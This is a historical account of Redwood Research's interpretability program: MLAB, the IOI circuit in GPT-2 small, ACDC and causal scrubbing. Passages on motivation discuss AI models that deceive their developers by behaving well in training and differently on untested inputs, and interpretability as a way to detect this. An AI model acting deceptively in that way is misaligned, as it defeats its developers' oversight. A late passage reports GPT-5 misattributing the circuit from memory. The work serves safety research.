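# Redwood Research's interpretability program and the REMIX residency, 2022–23

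## How Redwood came to interpretability, and the MLAB bootcamp (2021–22)

Redwood Research is a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California. From late 2021 to early 2023, much of its staff worked on mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a neural network's behavior by the computations its internal parts perform. They studied small language models, especially GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers remember the program for its account of how that model picks the right name to finish a sentence (the indirect object identification, or IOI, circuit), for causal scrubbing, a strict test of such explanations, and for REMIX, a residency that brought newcomers to Berkeley to do this work in parallel. They also remember that the program ended with Redwood's leaders concluding that they should have worked on something else.

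### Redwood's beginnings

Redwood grew out of an earlier project that Buck Shlegeris and several colleagues dropped in mid-2021 to do experimental safety research, as Shlegeris and Greenblatt recount in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026). In a question-and-answer session that October, Redwood listed ten staff, with Nate Thomas as chief executive, Shlegeris as chief technology officer and Bill Zito as chief operating officer. Thomas sat on the board with Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a group working on the theory of AI alignment. By July 2022 Redwood had received more than $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum.

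Redwood's first project aimed to build a text classifier that nobody could fool. The classifier read a snippet of fiction and judged whether the last sentence involved an injury. People wrote passages meant to slip past it (a parent lovingly smothering a child, for instance), and Redwood retrained it on the ones that succeeded, a procedure called adversarial training. Shlegeris explained in *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (2022), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, that the goal was to miss no injuries, even if that meant 60% false alarms.

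### The parts of a small transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If each word is one token, the sensible next token after "Petra Novak arrived late, and Petra" is "Novak". Training lowers the model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

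GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. At each position in the text, it keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as a code for the token at that position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, and after the last layer a fixed linear map turns the final position's vector into scores for the next token. Some layers consist of neurons and process each position separately. Only the model's 144 attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each position up to the current one, then copies information from those positions to the current one in proportion to the weights.

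Two heads in different layers can complete the sentence about Petra. The earlier head always puts its weight on the preceding position, so at "Novak" it adds to the stream the information that "Petra" came just before. At the second "Petra", where the text ends, the later head puts its weight on the position with that information and copies "Novak" from it, making "Novak" more likely as the next token. The later head is an induction head, which helps continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token earlier in the text. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behavior.

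Researchers test such a claim with ablation, which means replacing a component's output and seeing whether the behavior suffers, for example whether the loss rises. The result depends on the replacement. Suppose a head adds 11 along some direction of the stream when the preceding token is a name and 9 when it is not, equally often, and later layers have adapted to values around 10. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which removes the information about names but also the constant 10, and losing the constant may be enough to break the model. Mean ablation substitutes the average over many texts, which keeps the constant but gives the later layers a 10, a value the head never produces. Resampling ablation inserts the head's output from a run on some other text, so the later layers receive a 9 or an 11, as they did in training. Redwood came to prefer resampling and built causal scrubbing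 on it.

### Why interpretability

By late 2021 Redwood's leaders thought the classifier project had gone well, though Shlegeris now considers that judgment premature. They divided the research between adversarial training, whose team shrank to four people, and interpretability. In Shlegeris's account, circumstance had a lot to do with the choice of interpretability. Anthropic, then a new AI company, had shared unpublished work by Chris Olah and his collaborators that described small transformers in the terms used above and later appeared as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Christiano, whom Redwood consulted often, thought the direction reasonable and had some ideas for where to start. Shlegeris also believed it suited him, because he thought he was better than most people in AI safety at inventing mathematical concepts and devising experiments, and this is the part of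 the decision he now regrets most.

When Redwood Research announced REMIX in autumn 2022, it explained how interpretability might make AI safer. It hoped that mature interpretability could distinguish between two systems that behave identically throughout training, one that is helpful "for the right reasons" and one that is helpful because it is deceiving its developers.

If two models, one of them deceptive, give the same output on every training example, then no test of their outputs on those examples can tell them apart, and the training loss does not favor either. Their outputs differ only on some input that nobody tried, perhaps one where the deceptive model could do real damage. Before that happens, the difference lies in how each model arrives at its outputs, so a good enough account of the internal computation could reveal it. Adversarial training approaches the same problem from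 outside, by searching for the bad input in advance. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Shlegeris listed both among the things people will want to do a lot of just before deploying very powerful systems, and he described practicing on weak models as a fire drill.

This hope depends on how complete an explanation is, and not only on whether it contains something true, because an explanation that covers most of a model's behavior could still miss the deception. For some time Redwood had no clear standard for judging completeness, which it later described in an announcement as a big bottleneck on sharing the work among many people. In the same announcement, Redwood acknowledged that almost no interesting behavior of any machine learning model had been explained yet, even in models that were tiny by the standards of the day.

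### MLAB

Redwood also began to train people while it was changing direction. Shlegeris had learned web programming at 19 at App Academy, a coding bootcamp, and wanted to teach machine learning with the same intensity. He designed a curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, App Academy's co-founder. In November 2021, Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the AI safety community, invited applications for the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). It would run in Berkeley from January 3 to 22, 2022, for about 20 people, with all expenses paid.

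In the end, 28 people took part in the first bootcamp, according to *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck Shlegeris and Max Nadeau, 2022). On the podcast, Shlegeris remembers about 40, which is the number of places Redwood planned for the second run. That run took place in August 2022, with planned dates of August 15 to September 2.

Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, five or six days a week, on top of lectures and readings. According to Redwood Research's description of the January schedule, they began with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and wrote a simple clone of part of it, including backpropagation, which calculates how each of a network's parameters affects the loss. They also built an image-recognition network from scratch and loaded trained weights into it. In the second week, on transformers, they implemented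 the language models BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned them and tried interpretability techniques on GPT-2. The third week covered reinforcement learning, methods for splitting a model across several processors, and more interpretability, and an optional fourth week was for projects. Hardly any of this was about alignment itself, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris reasoned that alignment research on real systems takes the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well learn the systems first.

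Redwood planned to teach the insides of transformers more systematically in August, because its staff had spent the intervening months studying them. Participants in that run rated their likelihood of recommending future MLAB programs to a friend or colleague at 9.2 out of 10 on average. The rating shows that they liked the course, but it is weaker evidence of what the course changed, since most of them had come because they already cared about the subject.

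Later careers are better evidence, though Redwood has published no full count. It hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the January run, where about two thirds of the group were students who could not have started a job right away. Shlegeris thinks that many MLAB participants, maybe a majority, now work on AI safety, though he grants that plenty of them would have done so anyway. One probable exception is a young quantitative trader who told the organizers he was very unlikely to give up his salary for safety work and now does it at an AI company. Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation group METR, also found the course useful. Ryan Greenblatt came to Redwood around December 2021 to write and teach MLAB material, worked for a while on the theory of adversarial training, and then moved to interpretability, where he became one of the program's central researchers.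 Arthur Conmy wrote up his favorite parts of the bootcamp in *Technical AI alignment* and later worked on the IOI circuit.

According to its page about the program, Redwood did not plan a third run of MLAB but offered the curriculum on request. Other people kept teaching from it. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week course based on MLAB, and *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* offered a condensed version for about ten people. ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0* lists MLAB among its inspirations. The longest-running course to grow out of MLAB is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which scheduled its ninth run for October and November 2026. ARENA's second edition drew its curriculum partly from MLAB and partly from a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton.

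### Polysemanticity and capacity

The two-head circuit above is unusual in that each part has one function. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated features of the input, which is called polysemanticity, and no short description of such a neuron is accurate. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied when training should be expected to produce these neurons. They treated the network's dimensions as a limited resource divided among features.

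Suppose a layer has D neurons and represents each feature *i* by a vector W_i with D entries. The capacity of the feature is the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The numerator measures the size of the feature's own vector, and the denominator adds to this the vector's overlap with all the others. A feature whose vector is at right angles to every other has capacity 1. Two equally long vectors in one dimension have capacity ½ each, and three spread evenly around a plane have ⅔ each. The capacities of all the features add up to at most D.

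The network that minimizes the loss divides its limited capacity so that a little more would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that has part of a dimension. Some features are so valuable that more capacity would lower the loss by more than this amount even when they have a whole dimension to themselves, and these get exactly 1. For others, even the first bit of capacity would lower the loss by less, and these get none. Only the features in between share dimensions, and those produce polysemantic neurons.

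Scherlis and colleagues then worked out a case that they could solve exactly. The task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature *i*, using fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares a mixture of features. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

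where k, the kurtosis, is the average of x_i⁴. The left-hand term is the error on the features themselves. The right-hand term is the cost of interference, that is, of correlations between features that the network invents. As k grows, interference becomes cheap by comparison, and k is large when features are rare. The intuition is that two rare features seldom turn up together, so they can share space without often getting in each other's way.

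A feature gets a whole dimension once its importance reaches a threshold λ. Features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where k is the kurtosis of the feature's distribution. A normally distributed feature has k = 3, so the two limits coincide and no dimensions are shared. If the feature is absent two thirds of the time and normally distributed otherwise, k is 9, and features with importance between λ/4 and λ share dimensions.

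Anthropic's researchers had studied a similar toy model earlier in 2022 and noticed that features tended to stick at exactly 0 or exactly 1. The budget argument explains this. Anthropic's model compressed a long vector and recovered it, whereas Redwood's had a few neurons imitate the computation of many. Both models show the same broad pattern, which is some reason to think it does not depend on the details of either. Redwood also found that the way features group together differs between architectures, so designers might be able to make neurons easier to read.

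All of this assumes that the features are independent and can be listed beforehand, but nobody has such a list for a real language model. Redwood's other 2022 studies of small models, on induction heads in a two-layer transformer and on a transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, became test cases for causal scrubbing. In its main attempt to interpret GPT-2 small, Redwood mostly ignored the neurons and traced what the attention heads moved from one word to another.

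## The circuit for indirect object identification, and the automation of circuit search

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, who was also at UC Berkeley, explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They chose this task, indirect object identification (IOI), because it occurs in ordinary English and a three-step rule solves it: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. They knew of no larger attempt to explain a natural behavior of a language model from input to output.

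### The task and the measure

The team filled 15 sentence templates with random first names, places and objects, each a single token long. The two names could appear in either order in the opening clause. The team measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score, or logit, for the indirect object minus its logit for the subject. A logit difference of *d* makes "Mary" e^d times as likely as "John". The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of the sentences and gave it an average probability of 49%. The logit difference doesn't capture how the model decides that a name should come next, since that raises both scores alike.

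For ablations, the team wrote a second set of sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Charlie gave a drink to". These have the same grammar as the IOI sentences but no right answer. To knock out a head at some position, the team replaced its output there with its average over sentences in the second set from the same template. An average over the IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, because every IOI sentence repeats a name.

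### Path patching

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position. What it copies depends on a separate value vector. One head can therefore influence a later one through its queries, its keys or its values, and knocking out the earlier head does not reveal which, because the change spreads everywhere. The team invented path patching to isolate a single connection. To find out how head A acts on the queries of a later head B, they proceeded as follows:

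1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with A's output from the three-name run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, so that A's change cannot reach B through them, but let the layers of neurons recompute.
3. Record the query that B would compute in this run.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more with the recorded query in B and everything after B recomputed. The drop in logit difference measures the connection.

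The team worked backward from the output. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits and found that patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). They then patched paths into the queries of those heads, found four more heads in layers 7 and 8, and continued back to the first layers. They also tested what each head did. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 seemed to copy names. When the team passed a name's vector through these heads' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

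### One sentence through the circuit

In the sentence about Mary and John, the circuit starts at "went", where two previous-token heads record that "John" came just before. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position to the residual stream. Four induction heads attend to "went", because of the record that "John" precedes it, and supply much the same information. Induction heads normally help to predict the token they attend to, which here would be "went", but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to the first "John".

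At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) put about half their attention on the second "John" and copy information from it. This information enters the queries of the three name-mover heads and steers them away from both mentions of "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers do the reverse, lowering the score of the name they attend to. The team guessed that this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Eight backup heads bring the total to 26 heads in 7 classes in the preprint, but the abstract of the conference version gives 28.

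The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position. The team inserted these heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original run. When the inserted output pointed to the wrong position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" became the more likely of the two names. When the position was right but the name was wrong, the logit difference fell only to 1.77. The logit difference is roughly 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* and *t* are 1 if the position and the name are correct and −1 if they are swapped.

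The account is incomplete because the team did not study the layers of neurons, although the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

### The backup heads

To check that they had found every name mover, the team knocked out all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had barely affected the output before now pushed it toward the right name, and so did even one of the negative name movers. The team called the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers. Four had behaved much like name movers even before the knockout, and the other four were a mixed group. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but the team did not test this.

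Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be reacting to the loss. They share a layer with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so a change to those name movers cannot reach them, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) excludes them from its study of self-repair for that reason. The other six are a problem for ablation in general, because a head can produce most of a behavior in normal operation even though removing it changes almost nothing.

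### Three tests of the circuit

The team therefore set three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit C is knocked out, and let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56.

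A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after both lose the same heads, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. If a model has two interchangeable mechanisms for a task, a circuit with just one of them is faithful, but removing that mechanism from both circuit and model makes the circuit fail while the model still does the task. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps. A greedy search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something that matters.

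The minimality criterion tests whether every head *v* is needed. For some subset K, removing *v* should change the result, as measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. Every head met the low bar of changing the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without backup or negative heads, did about as well as the full one on faithfulness, the measure people usually quote. It did worse on completeness when tested with random subsets and whole classes of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

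The team also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The team conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

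### Path patching as a test of whole explanations

These criteria score sets of heads, but a circuit is also a claim about which head acts on which. At Redwood, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned path patching into a test of such claims. A hypothesis lists the paths from input to output that matter and implies that no others do. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to the stream. Its output is

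x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path. If f₁ doesn't use f₀'s result, then the x inside the last f₀ can come from a different text without changing the output. The general method expands a whole network in this way, feeds the real text to the paths on the list and another text to the rest, and measures how much the output changes. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change under a baseline hypothesis.

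Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer model without neurons. In that account, the query and value come straight from the tokens, and the key comes from a previous-token head. The account is correct as far as it goes, but it explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads do, on a scale where 0% is no better than claiming that they do nothing. Most of the shortfall in queries and values came from first-layer heads that attend to their own token and pass on a transformed copy, which the induction heads also read. Adding such paths raised the figure to 48.6%.

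### ACDC

Finding the IOI circuit took many rounds of manual patching. Conmy then worked with Augustine Mavor-Parker, Aengus Lynch, Stefan Heimersheim and Adrià Garriga-Alonso to automate the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). A person still has to choose the behavior, the prompts and the level of detail, and then work out what the parts the algorithm keeps do.

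ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are layers of neurons and attention heads, with the heads often split into query, key and value. Each component reads a stream that all earlier components have added to, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. This gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges. Each prompt has a corrupted version that does not elicit the behavior, like the three-name sentences above.

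The algorithm starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it replaces the value carried by each incoming edge, one at a time, with the edge's value on the corrupted prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the reduced graph's, Σ p log(p/q), where *p* is the model's probability for a token and *q* is the reduced graph's. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge. Otherwise, it restores the edge. Earlier deletions can affect later tests, so the order in which ACDC visits the edges can change the result, and in one experiment it did.

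On the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that people had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues encoded that circuit with 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them. On IOI, an eight-minute run on one GPU found nine heads, all among the original 26.

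Conmy and colleagues also varied τ and scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the known circuits from the rest, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI, 0.85 on greater-than and 0.98 on a circuit for completing Python documentation, beating two older pruning methods on all three.

These scores depend heavily on the settings. ACDC's IOI score fell to 0.59 when it optimized the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, and to 0.54 when it replaced edges with zeros. It also tended to miss the negative name movers, because it selects for performance and these heads reduce it. With a threshold low enough to find them, it kept 443 edges and included heads that the IOI team had not listed. Some of those heads may belong in the circuit, since Conmy and colleagues warned that the hand-made circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones.

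ACDC came partly out of REMIX. In their acknowledgements, Conmy and colleagues wrote that the work would not have been possible without Redwood's support through the program. They credited Oliver Hayman with an earlier prototype built during REMIX, and Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, with the name.

### How the IOI circuit has held up

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit alone on sentences that repeat "Mary", where the three-step rule has no answer. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 with one extra "Mary" and to 1.23 with two. The circuit's went from 3.12 to 2.72 and then 3.17, so on these prompts it did better than the model it was supposed to explain. This happened because knocking out everything outside the circuit also cut the duplicate-detecting heads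 off from every name except the second "John", which marked John as the name to suppress. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the same heads, and 92% and 85% of the edges overlapped. The components therefore carry over to changed prompts, but the simple rule does not explain how the full model still usually gets the answer right. The circuits also differ among the original prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small's circuits fall into groups that depend strongly on the order of the names.

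The 87% faithfulness score is also sensitive to how it is calculated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated it using other reasonable methods. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages lowered the score. Ablating edges instead of whole heads, which is closer to what the circuit claims, pushed the median well above 100%. Scores for single prompts varied so widely that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the parts that supply it, whereas mean ablation preserves that information. The choice of ablation also explains one of ACDC's apparent failures, on tiny transformers with a known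 program built in. Conmy and colleagues had compared circuits found by resampling with an answer key that assumed zero ablation. When the key and the search assumed the same ablation, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran formal statistical tests on six published circuits. They tested whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt, whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its original performance, and whether every edge is needed. The two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed all three. The IOI circuit failed all three, and about 20% of its edges could be removed without loss. It was still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so the finding is real but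 imprecise.

Two studies support the central part of the circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found that the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 small to meet a 0.9 threshold for sufficiency was three of the four S-inhibition heads, while no pair scored above 0.47. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found that removing a small subspace of the residual stream at the second mention of the subject reduced GPT-2 small's ability to tell the names apart to about chance. The same effect in five other models, including Llama 3.1, required removing a subspace at the end of the sentence as well. The route through the second "John" thus seems real in GPT-2 small, but larger models depend on it less.

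### Faster methods

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together, as

effect ≈ (corrupted value − normal value) · gradient

where the gradient shows how the task measure responds to a small change in what the edge carries. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are crude. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they explain only about 27% of the variance in the true effects on the Python task, yet EAP recovers known circuits better than ACDC, because it only has to rank the edges correctly. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the normal input. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, this helps where the gradient happens to be flat at the normal input even though the edge matters.

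*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares such methods across four tasks, including IOI. EAP-IG did best on average. MIB does not include ACDC, so it does not show directly that EAP-IG beats it. The baseline closest to ACDC is exact patching of every edge. On a scale where 0 means that circuits of every size match the model, exact patching scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 0.03 for EAP-IG. In the larger Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49 against 0.02, possibly because it needs so much compute that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in a competition on the same benchmark matched or beat these baselines by combining several methods or by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples.

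Even with a faster search, the size of a circuit depends on how faithful it has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in a conventionally trained model, circuits found with EAP-IG reached 85% faithfulness on IOI with 1,000 edges but needed 16,000 to reach 95%.

Researchers have since begun training agents to do the search. *MechRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to prune edges, and the agent found circuits for new behaviors without starting a fresh search each time. IOI is no longer a clean test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because they may recall the published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, described the name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

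## Causal scrubbing: a test for explanations of a network

The IOI team devised its own criteria for judging its circuit, and other researchers devised theirs. Meng and colleagues, looking for where GPT-2 stores facts, replaced the activations of the neurons they suspected and found that the model then behaved as if an edited fact were true. Anthropic's researchers gave six lines of evidence for their account of induction heads. Assessing any of these results required judgment and a deep understanding of both the behavior and the explanation. That would be hard to sustain with many people producing explanations in parallel, as Redwood was planning.

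Redwood Research released *Causal Scrubbing*, by Lawrence Chan, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Jenny Nitishinskaya and Ansh Radhakrishnan, in December 2022. *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a single test for a wide range of explanations and compared it to property-based testing in software, where a program generates many cases and checks that a stated property holds in all of them.

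The idea owed a lot to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was working on what it called heuristic explanations of model behavior. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, acknowledges this influence and describes the method as a form of defeasible reasoning, in which a good argument can still be overturned by a further one. ARC also hoped to use explanations that no person would need to understand, and Redwood shared this interest. If explanations had a formal score, a program could search for an explanation of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one act alike. The structure of that explanation might then reveal whether the strong model was deceptive.

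### The three parts of a hypothesis

The thing to explain is an average over a dataset, usually the model's loss. A hypothesis about it has three parts:

- G, a graph of the model's computation. Its nodes are computations, and its edges show which results feed into which. G must give the same output as the model on every input, but researchers may otherwise divide it up as they like.
- I, the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
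- c, a correspondence that assigns each node of I to a different node of G. Wherever I has an edge, G must have one between the corresponding nodes.

Under the hypothesis, any part of G with no counterpart in I is unimportant. Causal scrubbing tests the claim that a node's activations on two inputs are interchangeable when the node's feature has the same value on both. This is weaker than a claim about how the node encodes the feature, which the correspondence does not specify.

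### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits, at the same time:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and keep its correct answer for computing the loss.
2. Start at the output. For each important node that feeds into it, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on that node's feature.
3. Treat that draw as the new reference for the node, and repeat the procedure for whatever feeds into it, back to the model's inputs.
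4. Wherever unimportant nodes feed into a node, give them their values on an unrelated random input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork and compare it with the correct answer from step 1. Average the loss over many reference inputs.

If a node feeds into several others, the algorithm copies it for each route so that each copy can receive a different input. This turns the graph into a tree.

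The Redwood team illustrated the method with a network that takes three numbers and a true-or-false label as input. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, node B checks whether the second does, node D checks whether either does, and node C is unimportant.

Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7, True). D's feature is true, so the algorithm may draw (8, 0, 4, True) for D, where the 8 makes the feature true. A and B must now match this new input. A's first number must be above 3 and B's second number must be 3 or less, so the algorithm might draw a 9 for A and a 2 for B. The other numbers that reach A and B come from unrelated inputs, as does everything that reaches C. If the hypothesis is right, A's output means "true", B's means "false" and D's means "true", as it did for the reference. The loss then stays the same, even though only the label remains from the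 original input.

Now suppose A really checks whether the first number exceeds 6. The algorithm may still replace the 8 with a 5, because both exceed 3. This changes A's output to "false", which changes D's output and raises the loss.

Redwood reported the result as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the loss after scrubbing, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction. In a later comment on the *Causal Scrubbing* post, Shlegeris doubted that anything simpler would have worked, because he saw no way to get one number for a whole explanation except by making every replacement together.

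### The case for resampling

All of these replacements are resampling ablations. Redwood objected to replacing activations with zeros or averages because these values may never occur in normal operation and can have arbitrary effects. Suppose a component is irrelevant to a task, but setting it to its average happens to raise the model's numerical answers. If those answers tend to be too low, the ablation improves performance. If they tend to be too high, the ablation worsens performance and makes the component look important.

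Zero and mean ablation can also hide a component that matters. For example, a model trained with dropout might normally rely on modules 1 and 2, with module 3 as a backup when module 2 is switched off. Zeroing module 2 activates module 3, so performance hardly changes and module 2 appears useless. Resampling replaces module 2's output with a normal-looking value from another input, so module 3 stays inactive and performance drops.

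### Balancing parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It classified random strings with 99.99% accuracy and a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the answers raised the loss to 4.30.

The team had already worked out an explanation by other means. A string is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses (the count test) and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones (the horizon test). In the explanation, head 0.0 computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end, and layers of neurons turn these proportions into test results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then pass on the count result, and head 2.1 passes on the horizon result.

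Scrubbing only the claims about the outputs of heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 recovered 88% of the loss. The team had noticed that head 2.0 also reacts when a string starts with a closing parenthesis, and adding this check to the count test raised the recovered loss to 93%. The omission was not apparent from the 88% figure, because strings that pass the count test usually pass the corrected test too.

More specific claims scored lower. Specifying that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 lowered the score from 93% to 88%. Replacing head 0.0's input to those two heads with its output on random strings still gave a score of 84%, so the claim about what head 0.0 contributes to them accounts for only four points.

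The explanation of head 2.1 had a bigger problem. When the team drew a separate string for each position, requiring it to give the same result on the horizon test there, the score was 77%. Some positions that pass the test still contain slight evidence that the string is unbalanced. One such position can be enough to make the model answer "unbalanced", and up to 40 separate draws usually produced at least one. Head 0.0 also attends a little to earlier positions, which was part of the cause, and correcting its proportions for this raised the score to 84%. The complete explanation, which combined up to 51 different inputs in one run, recovered 72%.

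A model that ignored the string would have scored better. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so always giving "balanced" a probability of 26% would produce a loss of about 0.57, compared with the scrubbed model's 1.22, and would recover about 87% by the same formula. Redwood acknowledged after publication that its final explanation did worse than a constant guess, and that it should have included the comparison. It replied that the scrubbed model remains very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and that recalibrating its probabilities would probably make it much better than the constant guess. The scrubbed model's accuracy gives this some support, at 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

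### Induction

The other test case was an explanation of induction heads that many researchers already accepted. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes experiments on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no layers of neurons. The team identified two induction heads in the second layer and selected passages of web text ending in a token after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these passages was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on other text instead. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 gap, so they are not comparable with the parenthesis scores, where 0% meant shuffled answers.

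The team scrubbed the standard account's three claims (queries and values straight from the tokens, keys from a previous-token head) separately and then together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current or preceding token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
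| Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

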